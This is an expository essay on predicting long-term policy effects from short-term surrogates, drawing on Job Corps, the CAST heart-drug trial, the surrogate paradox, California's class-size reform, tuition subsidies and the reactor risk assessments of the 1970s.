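In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) try to correct for unrecorded traits such as ability. They test their method on data from one trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the data into two samples, so the samples were comparable by design, and used earnings and employment in years two and three to predict outcomes in year four.

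The trial found a gain of $15.30 in weekly earnings. The standard index predicted $7.05, less than half, even though it was predicting only one year ahead. Participants had spent time training instead of earning, so their low early earnings were partly an investment. But in the second sample, low earnings are often a sign of lower ability, so they predict low earnings later. A library entry based on Riverside, where staff pushed people straight into jobs, would have been a poor basis for predicting the effects of Job Corps.

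Hung and Chen use two recorded traits as proxies, or indirect measures, for the hidden traits. These are whether people held a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. Each proxy measures the hidden traits badly, but under certain conditions the two together are enough to remove the hidden traits' influence. The resulting estimate was $16.43, close to the trial's. However, its standard error was $7.92, larger than the trial's $5.49, so the method lost the gain in precision, and the estimate was also statistically compatible with the standard index's $7.05.

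One condition is that a person's first language has no bearing on later earnings once early outcomes, recorded characteristics and the hidden trait are known. This is easy to doubt. The method also still assumes that the treatment affects later earnings only through the surrogates, and the proxies don't correct for any pathway the surrogates miss.

Another approach does not rely on surrogacy but needs many finished experiments. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 experiments run by the delivery company DoorDash. They predicted a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, based on how effects had developed in past experiments with a similar early pattern.

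This allows for treatments that continue after the early measurements and so have later effects that the surrogates can't reflect. Many policies, such as a carbon tax, keep changing what people do long after their first year. In the DoorDash data, treatment effects and ordinary outcomes followed detectably different trends, which is evidence that surrogacy and comparability don't both hold. The new method predicted more accurately than two simplified versions of the surrogate index. Hartog and colleagues could not test the original index because they had only group averages.

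The method relies on results from past experiments instead of assuming surrogacy. A company can collect dozens of 55-day experiments in a few years, but no government has dozens of finished forty-year trials of policies like universal preschool.

### From twenty years to forty

Of the nine trials that Bernard and colleagues studied, only the deworming trial lasted longer than 12 years, and about half lasted seven years or less. The preschool planner is forecasting forty years ahead, twice the length of the longest trial. Bernard and colleagues expected errors to grow with the time between the surrogates and the outcome, and their estimates suggested this but were too imprecise to confirm it. Researchers also tend to follow up trials whose early effects looked large and likely to last, so the method may do worse on an ordinary policy than it did on these nine.

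A forty-year horizon also makes the second sample hard to find. To predict earnings in 2066 from children's early outcomes in 2026, a planner needs people whose early outcomes were recorded in about 1986, in a form that matches today's measures. Comparability then means that childhood outcomes will predict earnings over the next forty years as they did over the last forty. A crucial part of this assumption is that employers will keep paying more to workers with more education.

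A planner could avoid needing such old records by joining two shorter predictions, one from childhood to age 20 and another from age 20 to middle age. Each would need its own surrogacy assumption. If each captured half of the true effect, as the index did on average in the nine trials, the two together would capture a quarter.

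## Heart-rhythm drugs that worked as expected and raised deaths

A forecast that captures only a quarter of an effect still gets its direction right, but in the 1980s American doctors got the direction wrong with a causal chain of just two links. They expected certain drugs to steady the heartbeat, and a steadier heartbeat to prevent deaths. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but when researchers finally counted deaths in a trial, patients on two of the drugs had died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

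### The case for suppressing extra beats

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, put the increase in the risk of cardiac death at almost fourfold. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The argument for prescribing them had two links:

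1. The drugs reduce extra beats.
2. Having fewer extra beats makes a patient less likely to die.

Studies had provided good evidence for the first link, that the drugs effectively suppressed irregular beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs for patients whose irregular heartbeats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

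The second link was only a correlation. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) noted in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that extra beats predicted cardiac death independently of how badly the heart pumped. This partly addressed the worry that a damaged heart causes both the extra beats and the death, but it didn't show what would happen if a doctor removed the beats and left the damage. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in 1982 with 500 patients, four drugs and a placebo. The pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths.

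### What the trial found

The institute then sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to see whether one of them suppressed the beats. By the end of March 1989 this had worked for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients went on to the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. The trial therefore checked the first link, that a drug suppressed the extra beats, in each patient before testing whether treatment reduced deaths.

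On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far and found "to its surprise", as the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* put it, that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. Two years later, Echt and colleagues published the final counts, which covered an average follow-up of ten months.

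| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes other than the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems (fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks) were equally common in both groups, so a reviewer who watched only for those would have found nothing wrong. Echt and colleagues could not say how the drugs had killed people. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

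The trial covered only patients with few or no symptoms, and the preliminary report left open whether the results applied to anyone else. The FDA had approved the drugs for sicker patients, so the trial did not directly test the approved use.

### How two encouraging links can hide a harmful policy

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this kind of failure a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the final outcome, yet the treatment makes the final outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several formal criteria that statisticians had proposed for a good one. The directions of the two links therefore don't determine the direction of the treatment's overall effect.

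VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, used a looser version that requires only a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. He proved that the paradox can occur only if at least one of three things is true: the treatment also does harm by a path that bypasses the surrogate, something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome (confounding), or the people whose surrogate the treatment improves are not the people a better surrogate would help.

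Older treatments for high cholesterol illustrate a direct harmful path. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, the treatments cut cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, so both links held. But deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. A later trial of simvastatin, a newer drug, cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Cholesterol was the surrogate in all of these trials, so whether a surrogate can be trusted depends on the treatment's other effects.

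Because of confounding, an intervention can have the opposite effect from the one a correlation would lead us to expect, even if it has no side effects. People who see a doctor often are more likely to die soon than people who rarely do, because illness causes both the visits and the deaths. Suppose a government introduces a charge for appointments, and visits fall. If the visits were helping patients, deaths will rise, even though someone relying on the correlation would expect them to fall.

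Effects on different people are the hardest of the three to spot, because both causal links can be true and the treatment can have no side effects. In this example, higher values of S (the surrogate) and Y (the outcome) are better.

| Share of people | Treatment changes S by | Raising S by 1 changes Y by | Treatment changes Y by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

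The treatment raises S on average, and raising S raises Y on average. But the treatment raises S only in people whom a higher S harms, not in those who would benefit from it.

Suppose longer hours of childcare help most children, but a subsidy lengthens hours only in families whose children would have done better at home. One trial would show that the subsidy lengthens hours. Another, which gave longer hours to randomly chosen children, would show that longer hours help. A reviewer would pass both links even though the subsidy does harm.

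The missing part has a precise form. Write a for the treatment's effect on one person's S, and b for the effect on that person's Y of raising S by 1. If the treatment works only through S, it changes that person's Y by ab, and across everyone

average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if people with a large a tend to have a large b, negative if they tend to have a small b, and zero if either effect is the same for everyone. Here the equation is −0.4 = 0.08 − 0.48, and multiplying the two average effects gives only the 0.08. Separate studies of the two links, however large and well run, measure the averages of a and b but not the covariance.

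### Which explanation fits the heart drugs

The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the drugs had a similar effect on the surrogate in all participants. The problem is therefore unlikely to have been that the effects occurred in different people.

Confounding may explain why the expected benefit never appeared. If extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, removing them does nothing for the patient. But that doesn't explain why 37 more patients died in the group taking the drugs than in the other group. Because the researchers assigned the drugs at random, the drugs must have caused most of those extra deaths. Unless extra beats somehow protect people, the drugs had a harmful effect besides suppressing them.

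Nobody had established that the second link was true, so the heart drugs are not a clean example of true links that add up to a false conclusion. A reviewer in 1985 could have noticed that this link rested on correlation. The argument also left out the drugs' harmful effect, which would have been much harder to find.

Sometimes there was reason to suspect harm beforehand. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, makes the heart contract more forcefully, and it improved patients' capacity for exercise. The FDA was concerned because other drugs that work this way had proved harmful over the long term. Researchers therefore ran a trial that counted deaths, and 29% of patients on milrinone died compared with 23% on placebo. A policy reviewer can likewise look up the long-term results of similar policies.

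### Conditions that rule the paradox out

By VanderWeele's result, a reviewer who could exclude all three problems could trust the signs. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out a less demanding route, which it credits to Parast and colleagues (2024). Again taking higher values as better, three conditions are together enough:

- People with a higher S tend to have a higher Y.
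- Treatment shifts S upwards, so that treated people are at least as likely as untreated people to exceed any given level.
- Among people with the same S, the treated do at least as well on Y as the untreated.

We can show that these conditions are enough by considering a hypothetical group of untreated people with the same spread of S as the treated group. The first two conditions imply that this group does at least as well as the real untreated group, and the last implies that the treated group does at least as well as the hypothetical one. The treatment therefore can't lower Y overall.

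A reviewer can check the upward shift in any trial that measures S, however short. Old records are enough to check the association between S and Y, since the argument works even if that association holds only among untreated people. The comparison at equal S is harder to check because it requires the late outcomes of treated people. It is a one-sided form of the surrogacy assumption, as it allows the treatment to have extra effects as long as they do no harm. For the heart drugs, it meant that a patient whose extra beats a drug had suppressed should be no more likely to die than a patient who had few extra beats without the drug. Doctors had plenty of data on patients with few extra beats, but until the trial nobody had enough data on deaths among patients taking the drugs.

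The same gap can hide the problem in the 40/60 example. Suppose that, without treatment, S is 1 for half of the larger group and 0 for everyone else, and that Y is 0 for anyone whose S is 0. Every untreated person with S = 1 then has Y = 1, so S predicts Y perfectly in the untreated records. Among treated people with S = 1, more than half come from the group that a higher S harms, and the average Y is about −0.14. The untreated records can't show this harm because nobody in that group has S = 1 without treatment.

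Large enough average effects can rule out average harm. If S and Y are both yes-or-no outcomes, a and b are each between −1 and 1 for every person, so (1 − a)(1 − b) is never negative and ab is at least a + b − 1. If the treatment works only through S, its average effect on Y must therefore be at least the sum of the two average effects minus 1. In the example that is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the example is the worst case its averages allow. To rule out average harm, the two average effects would have to add up to at least 1. Even Riverside's successful job programme raised early employment by only about 0.12, and each further link in a chain subtracts another 1 from the minimum.

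Statisticians have looked for tests that use the data more fully. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that involve only observed data, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes them as sufficient and almost necessary. If the data meet these conditions, the treatment does no harm on average. Otherwise, harm is usually still possible, but the reviewer hasn't shown that it occurs.

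*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) gives a probability instead. The method uses a finished study that recorded both S and Y to estimate how Y varies with S, with one curve for treated people and one for untreated people. It then alters those curves in many ways and finds how often the treatment would be harmful in a new study. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends the idea to evidence from several trials, with weaker assumptions about how far their results carry over to a new one. This probability depends on how much the analyst lets the curves change, and calculating it requires a relevant finished study. After 1989, the data on deaths among people taking encainide and flecainide could have provided that starting point for moricizine, but nothing comparable was available in 1985.

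All these conditions concern averages or whole groups, so a treatment that meets them can still hurt some people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes an extreme case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody, yet the treatment still worsens some people's final outcome. It harms them directly, not through the surrogate, and the average doesn't show this harm if enough other people benefit.

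### A childbirth checklist in India

A causal chain can also fail without doing harm. The World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist lists practices that studies have associated with better births. In a large trial across 24 districts of India, coaches helped birth attendants use it. *Surrogate endpoints in global health research* (Pai, Schumacher and Abimbola, 2018) reports that attendants with coaching followed the recommended practices more closely than those without, but deaths of mothers and babies did not differ significantly between the two groups.

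Pai and colleagues attribute this to problems before and after the attendant's work. A woman in labour may reach the clinic too late. If she needs a hospital, she may be unable to get to one, or it may not be equipped for a caesarean or a blood transfusion. Better practice at the clinic can't make up for these missing support factors, which are much like the money and time that mothers in Bangladesh lacked.

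They also argue that randomised trials may have little value for a tool like this, because there is already strong evidence that each practice on the list works. This result makes that argument hard to accept. The evidence for the separate practices had led people to expect fewer deaths, and only a trial that counted deaths showed that none of the expected improvement was detectable. Their more useful proposal is that researchers should map exactly where a tool enters a patient's care, and then study whether the later steps happen. In rural India, that would have meant finding out how many women with complications reached a hospital that could operate, which a reviewer could have done before anyone printed the checklist.

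## College subsidies and smaller classes when applied to everyone

Hospitals in rural India already lacked what mothers needed when the checklist arrived. A large policy can itself create a similar shortage. One new preschool can find good teachers because few other schools are looking for them, but a city that opens two hundred at once may not find enough.

General equilibrium effects are the changes in wages, prices and other people's choices that occur when a policy is big enough to shift a whole market. An experiment on a few hundred people barely changes the market, so it measures a partial equilibrium effect, meaning the effect with wages and prices held fixed. A causal link can hold in an excellent small trial and still fail when the policy applies to everyone.

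### How more graduates lower graduates' pay

Suppose a government plans to cut tuition for every student. It has good evidence that lower fees bring more people into college and that graduates earn more. The evidence on fees usually comes from comparing students in places that charge different amounts, and the evidence on earnings comes from wages before the policy. A nationwide cut sets off a sequence that neither kind of evidence covers:

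1. Lower tuition persuades more young people to enrol.
2. A few years later, employers have more graduates to choose from and fewer workers who stopped at high school.
3. Graduates' pay falls relative to other workers' pay.
4. College becomes a worse investment, so many of the people whom the subsidy would have attracted decide not to go.

Heckman, Lochner and Taber, in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), simulated a $500 tuition subsidy, funded by a proportional tax, in the American economy of the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3% when wages were held fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust. Since about 45 in every 100 people already attended, the subsidy added about 2.4 people per hundred in the first simulation and 0.2 in the second.

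They also tried a $5,000 subsidy to see who would gain and lose over a lifetime. People who would attend college with or without it lost $7,654 in pay and $10,550 in higher taxes but received $18,624 from the subsidy, so they came out $420 ahead. People who would never attend gained $9,512 in pay because workers like them became scarcer, but they lost slightly more than that in tax. Using these people as an unaffected comparison group would be a mistake, since the policy changes their pay too.

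### What the 0.46% depends on

A longer companion paper, *Human Capital Formation and General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1999), describes the model. The simulated people differ in age, ability to learn and initial skills. They choose between high school and college by weighing after-tax lifetime earnings, tuition, and how much they like or dislike studying. They also decide how much to save and how long to spend training at work. Firms combine high-school workers, college graduates and capital, and pay for each according to what an extra unit adds to output. In the long run, wages settle where firms want to employ exactly as many graduates as there are.

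The effect of subsidizing college for everyone depends heavily on how easily firms can use graduates in place of high-school workers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Heckman and colleagues estimated at 1.441. At that value, a 1% rise in the ratio of graduates to high-school workers lowers graduates' relative pay by 1/1.441, or about 0.7%.

A rough calculation shows how such a small fall in pay can undo most of the policy. Let x be the long-run percentage rise in attendance, and let η be the percentage by which attendance falls when graduates' relative pay falls by 1%. Then

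x = 5.3 − η × 1.81x/σ

The 1.81 comes from the 45% attendance rate, at which a 1% rise in attendance raises the ratio of graduates to non-graduates by about 1.81%. Solving for x gives 5.3 / (1 + 1.81η/σ), which equals 0.46 if η is about 8.4. An η of 8.4 is a strong response, but lower pay lasts a whole career and the subsidy only a few years. If σ were twice as large, or η half as large, x would still be only about 0.84%. This version leaves out changes in taxes and interest rates, but it suggests that a reviewer should trust the conclusion that most of the 5.3% would disappear more than the exact figure of 0.46%.

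Heckman and colleagues report that the contrast holds under different tax schedules and in a version of the model where tuition costs rise with enrolment. Their assumption about borrowing matters more. The model has no students who want to attend college but can't borrow the money, because the researchers had earlier found that a lack of short-term credit was not an important obstacle. If it is an important obstacle, a subsidy would let in people who already wanted to go, and somewhat lower graduate pay would deter fewer of them.

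The other assumption is that students foresee the fall in graduates' pay. If they do, enrolment barely rises even at first. If they look only at current wages, the early rise is much closer to 5.3%, and a planner could collect several years of encouraging data before the extra graduates reached the labour market. Both figures also come from simulations, and neither paper compares them with the results of a real national subsidy.

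### From Tennessee's trial to every school in California

Smaller classes worked in a trial in Tennessee and then reached almost everyone in California. The trial, Project STAR, randomly assigned young pupils and their teachers in the late 1980s to small classes, regular classes, or regular classes with a teacher's aide. Small classes had about seven fewer pupils than regular ones. Krueger (1997), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, found that pupils' test scores rose by about 4 percentile points in their first year in a small class and about one more point in each later year. Aides made little difference. Many pupils left or joined during the experiment, which makes the results for later grades less certain.

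In July 1996, partly because of STAR, California offered schools $650 for each pupil in a class of 20 or fewer. The average class had 28.6 pupils. The scheme began with first grade and later covered kindergarten to third grade. Of the state's 895 districts, 851 had joined by December 1996, according to *Cal Update* (1996), a bulletin from the legislature's non-partisan Legislative Analyst's Office.

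Tennessee's trial needed few extra teachers, but California created 25,000 new posts in two years. When the plan began, experts quoted in Tes' *California in all-out drive to cut class size* expected it to need 20,000 new teachers in a state that certified about 5,000 a year. Education Week (1997) reported that 55% of the first 18,400 recruits were entry-level teachers, and that only slightly more than half of those had credentials. Some districts turned libraries and childcare rooms into classrooms. The Los Angeles Times (2002), citing a later evaluation, reported that a third of districts moved teachers out of the upper grades, which then became crowded.

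### What the inexperienced teachers cost

Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, estimated both the gain from smaller classes and the loss from new teachers. They compared changes in scores across grades and years within the same schools, which removes the effect of anything that affects a whole school in a given year. Ten fewer pupils per class raised maths scores by about 0.10 standard deviations and reading scores by about 0.06. Having a first-year teacher rather than one with at least two years' experience lowered maths scores by 0.10 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.07.

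From these matching figures, a reader might conclude that the new teachers cancelled the whole benefit. But every class got smaller, while only some classes got a new teacher who would otherwise have had an experienced one. If the share of first-year teachers rises by 7 percentage points, the average loss in maths is 0.07 × 0.10, or 0.007. Jepsen and Rivkin combined their estimates with the actual changes between 1995 and 1997:

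| Effect on maths scores (standard deviations) | All schools | Schools with mostly poor and mostly Black or Hispanic pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes | +0.126 | +0.114 |
| Less experienced teachers | −0.007 | −0.009 |
| Fewer fully certified teachers | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Total | +0.116 | +0.099 |

Statewide, the changes in the teaching force removed about 8% of the gain. By 2001 most of the recruits had gained experience and the loss had fallen to about 2%. The 2002 version of the study, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, had claimed that in schools with mostly Black pupils the decline in teaching quality partly or fully offset the benefit. The published figures don't support a loss on that scale for disadvantaged schools in general. The Public Policy Institute of California (2002) did find that pupils in Los Angeles gained little and that some may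 have done worse, while the next five largest districts gained more than the state as a whole.

The small loss may also be an underestimate. Experience and certificates explain little of the difference between good and bad teachers, so a hiring rush could lower quality in ways that neither measures. Jepsen and Rivkin checked whether teachers hired in years of heavy recruitment were less effective. They found no clear pattern, but California had no statewide test scores until the 1997–98 school year, after the heaviest hiring.

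New teachers also don't explain why California gained less than Tennessee, where about seven fewer pupils per class raised kindergarten scores by 0.20 standard deviations. Jepsen and Rivkin's estimate for California is smaller, even though it is for ten fewer pupils and holds teachers' experience and certification constant. Jepsen and Rivkin suggest that schools had trouble finding rooms, or that mixing pupils from different grades to stay under the limit of 20 harmed learning. If so, the scheme needed suitable rooms and single-grade classes as support factors, and the shortage of teachers was only one of its problems.

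### Children who left private schools

More recent research found a benefit that came from the reform's scale. Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020), in *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, estimated that smaller classes drew about 37,500 children from private into public schools. They put the direct effect of smaller classes on maths scores at 0.11 standard deviations and the effect of the newcomers at 0.16.

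To separate the two, they used the fact that some Californian primary schools end after fifth grade and others after sixth. Many of the newcomers returned to private education after primary school, so they left a year earlier where schools ended after fifth grade. They compared sixth-grade scores in both kinds of area, before and after the affected children arrived, and used fifth-grade scores to remove other differences.

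Part of the 0.16 reflects higher-scoring children joining the average, which doesn't benefit the children already there. These newcomers made up only about 2% of public enrolment in these grades. To raise the statewide average by 0.16 through their own scores alone, they would have had to score about eight standard deviations above everyone else. Gilraine and colleagues attribute well over half of the effect to the newcomers' influence on their classmates, but that is a very large influence for so few children, and a reviewer would want a second study before relying on it. The shift from private to public schools is easier to believe, since private enrolment fell in each grade as the reform reached it.

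### Missing links and interactions

The forecast left out the shortage of teachers. California's reform created new posts that brought in inexperienced teachers, and their weaker teaching lowered scores, which did not happen in Tennessee's trial. Even if smaller classes help as much as they did in the trial, the forecast is too high, and a reviewer can correct it by subtracting the omitted loss: 0.126 − 0.010 = 0.116.

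Class size and teacher experience would interact if new teachers made less use of a small class than experienced teachers do. The 0.126 would then shrink as the share of new teachers rose, and subtracting a separate loss would not be enough. Jepsen and Rivkin's equation only adds the two effects together, so it can't show whether this happened. Tennessee's data could help, because both new and experienced teachers there had classes of each size.

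The tuition case involves both problems. The planner's chain leaves out the effect of more graduates on enrolment, which is to lower it. This effect comes from an interaction, because what a degree adds to one person's pay depends on how many other people have degrees. A trial that offers subsidies to randomly chosen students can't detect it, because everyone in the trial faces the same national supply of graduates.

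### Looking for these effects before the full launch

A reviewer can find some missing links with simple arithmetic. In California, each new class needed a teacher, so comparing the number of new classes with the number of teachers qualifying each year would have revealed the shortage before the first class began.

Researchers can measure the consequences with a market-level experiment, randomly assigning whole towns to subsidise nobody, a quarter of those eligible, or everyone eligible. They can then estimate the effect on bystanders by comparing people without the subsidy in heavily subsidised towns with similar people elsewhere. The experiment can also show whether the policy's effect depends on how many people receive the subsidy, provided each town is close to a separate market. Neighbouring school districts were not separate markets in South Central Los Angeles, where teachers left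 for new posts in richer communities. The market for graduates may cover the whole country, and in that case no town could serve as a comparison group.

An equilibrium model can estimate a policy's effects across a whole country before anyone spends money on it, but only for the markets and responses that its builders include. Heckman and colleagues' model would not have shown any effects on classrooms or private schools.

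Staged expansion tests the policy on a growing share of the market. California reduced class sizes grade by grade, but nearly all districts started together, and there were no earlier statewide test scores for comparison. The rollout still revealed problems. In early 1997, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *K–12 Education* reported from a survey of 150 districts that the new teachers were less qualified than earlier recruits and that cheap space was running out. The office recommended delaying expansion from three grade levels to four. Jepsen and Rivkin later argued in *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement in California* (2002) for starting with low-performing schools in poor areas.

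The length of each stage matters as much as its size. California's losses from inexperienced teachers were worst at the start and then faded, so early results would have made the policy look worse than it was. If students failed to anticipate lower pay, early results from a tuition subsidy could greatly overstate its benefits.

### Writing the feedback as claims

A defender of claim-by-claim checking can reply that the method can handle general equilibrium effects, because a reviewer can add them to the list of claims and check them like any others.

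For tuition, the planner would add claims about how far an increase in graduates lowers their relative pay, how strongly students respond to that pay, and whether they see the change coming. Economists can estimate the first two from past wages and enrolment, and perhaps ask students about the third. It would also help to check that the planner's claims are consistent with each other. For example, advocates of wider college access often say that more graduates will reduce wage inequality by holding down graduates' pay. If they also forecast enrolment as if that pay will stay the same, they contradict themselves.

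The reply works here, but attendance and pay depend on each other, so the forecast requires solving for both together, as in the equation above, and not just checking each number separately. The composition claim is then that this model is right.

The reply is even stronger for California's teachers. The legislature had set its funding on the assumption that many of the new teachers would be near the bottom of the pay scale. The budget therefore implied that the state would hire many inexperienced teachers, and a reviewer only had to ask how well such teachers teach.

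The claim that children would transfer from private schools is a harder test of this method, because a reviewer had to think of it before checking it. The Legislative Analyst's Office had received reports of such transfers by December 1996, a few months into the reform. Before then, a reviewer could easily have checked the claim by asking parents. Someone who listed and checked every effect on teachers but no others would have corrected the forecast by about 0.01 standard deviations and missed a change that Gilraine and colleagues estimated at 0.16.

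## Reactor fault trees and the branches they left out

Nuclear engineers have argued about the danger of such omissions since the 1970s, when the US government tried to calculate the chance of a core melt, an accident that no large American reactor had yet had. In a core melt, a reactor loses its cooling water and the fuel overheats until it melts, which can release radioactive material. By 1978, the country's commercial reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a melt. That record suggested that melts happened less than about once every few hundred reactor-years, but it was too short to show whether the rate was one in a thousand or one in a million.

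The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the chance of a core melt from the failure rates of individual parts. Earlier estimates had varied widely. The team, led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of five either way. Before the study, an official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

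### From failed parts to a melted core

The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree starts with one failure, such as "no water from the backup pump", and traces it back to the smaller failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts whose failure rates engineers can look up. If any one of several faults could cause the failure, analysts add their probabilities, which is nearly exact when all are small. If the failure requires several independent faults together, they multiply the probabilities.

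Suppose a reactor loses its normal water supply once in ten years and has two backup pumps. Each pump fails with probability 0.01 when it is needed. Motor faults account for 0.006 of that, a valve left shut for 0.003, and loss of electrical power for 0.001. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the operators then fail to find other water one time in ten, the probability of a melt by this path is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in a million per year. Adding up all the paths gives the yearly probability of a melt for the whole reactor.

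Now suppose that the power cables for both pumps run through the same tray, so that whatever cuts the power to one pump also cuts it to the other. This is a shared-cause failure (engineers usually say "common cause"). A tenth of each pump's failures now disable both pumps, and the probability of losing both is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 1,000. A third pump would improve the independent figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. On the same cable tray it would achieve almost nothing, because the 0.001 would remain. Each pump still fails once in 100 demands, so a reviewer who checked the pumps' failure rates one at a time would find them correct. The error is in drawing the loss of power as two separate events when it is one.

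Like the separate claims behind a long-term policy, a reactor's parts have track records that the whole lacks. In 1978 a committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Commission. Its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of an accident that needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100. After 10,000 opportunities the chance of the accident is still only about 1%, but each failure has happened about 100 times, so engineers have had plenty of chances to study it. (The first two failures would have occurred together about once, not 10,000 times as the committee wrote.) Shared causes weaken this argument because they can produce several failures at once, before engineers have been able to learn from the separate ones.

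### The fire at Browns Ferry

In March 1975, seven months before the final study came out, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire among the electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their cables were not kept apart (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). If five independent systems each failed once in 100 demands, all five would fail together once in ten billion demands.

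After five and a half hours, the operators lost control of the last of the reactor's eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. The only water still reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another job. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final study and put the chance that it would have led to a melt at 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues objected to how the team calculated this. The last four valves had failed after 5.5 hours, so the team assumed that such valves fail at random after 5.5 hours on average, which implies a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But all four ran on compressed air from the same tank, which had run out. They compared the calculation to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it had a 15% chance of reaching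 500 miles on the next tank.

The committee concluded that the study had not predicted such a fire, since fire did not appear in it as an important way for an accident to start. Rasmussen's team considered shared causes, but only in event trees they had already selected for other reasons. An accident that had looked too improbable to select could become likely in a fire.

### What the Lewis committee endorsed

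The committee called the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. It could not say whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. Some of the failure rates were based on only a few observations, and many came from other industries. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the uncertainty this added.

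Outsiders also had great trouble checking the work. The report was nearly a foot thick, and committee members who tried to trace a single calculation had to go from the main report to one appendix after another. Splitting a forecast into claims does little to help a reviewer who can't tell how the claims fit together.

The committee accepted that no fault tree can include every possible accident. It asked whether the missing ones mattered, meaning that they would at least double the risk. In the three years since the study's publication, nobody had found a new accident path that large. Some members concluded that the missing paths could raise the risk by a small multiple at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complicated as a reactor and be highly confident that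 the true risk was well below the upper limit set by experience. That limit was less than a hundred times the study's estimate.

A missing accident path can only make the forecast too favourable, unlike a pathway missing from the preschool argument. But the study also left out some of the ways people rescue a failing reactor, as they had at Browns Ferry, and this makes the reactor look more dangerous than it is. The committee thought the study had quite likely underrated operators' ability to control accidents, but saw no easy way to weigh this against the human errors the study might have missed.

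In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the committee's review in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report (WASH-1400)*. The Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which the committee had found soothing and misleading, and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

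Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened and failed to close, so coolant drained for more than two hours. Because of misleading instruments, the operators believed the reactor held too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactive material escaped.

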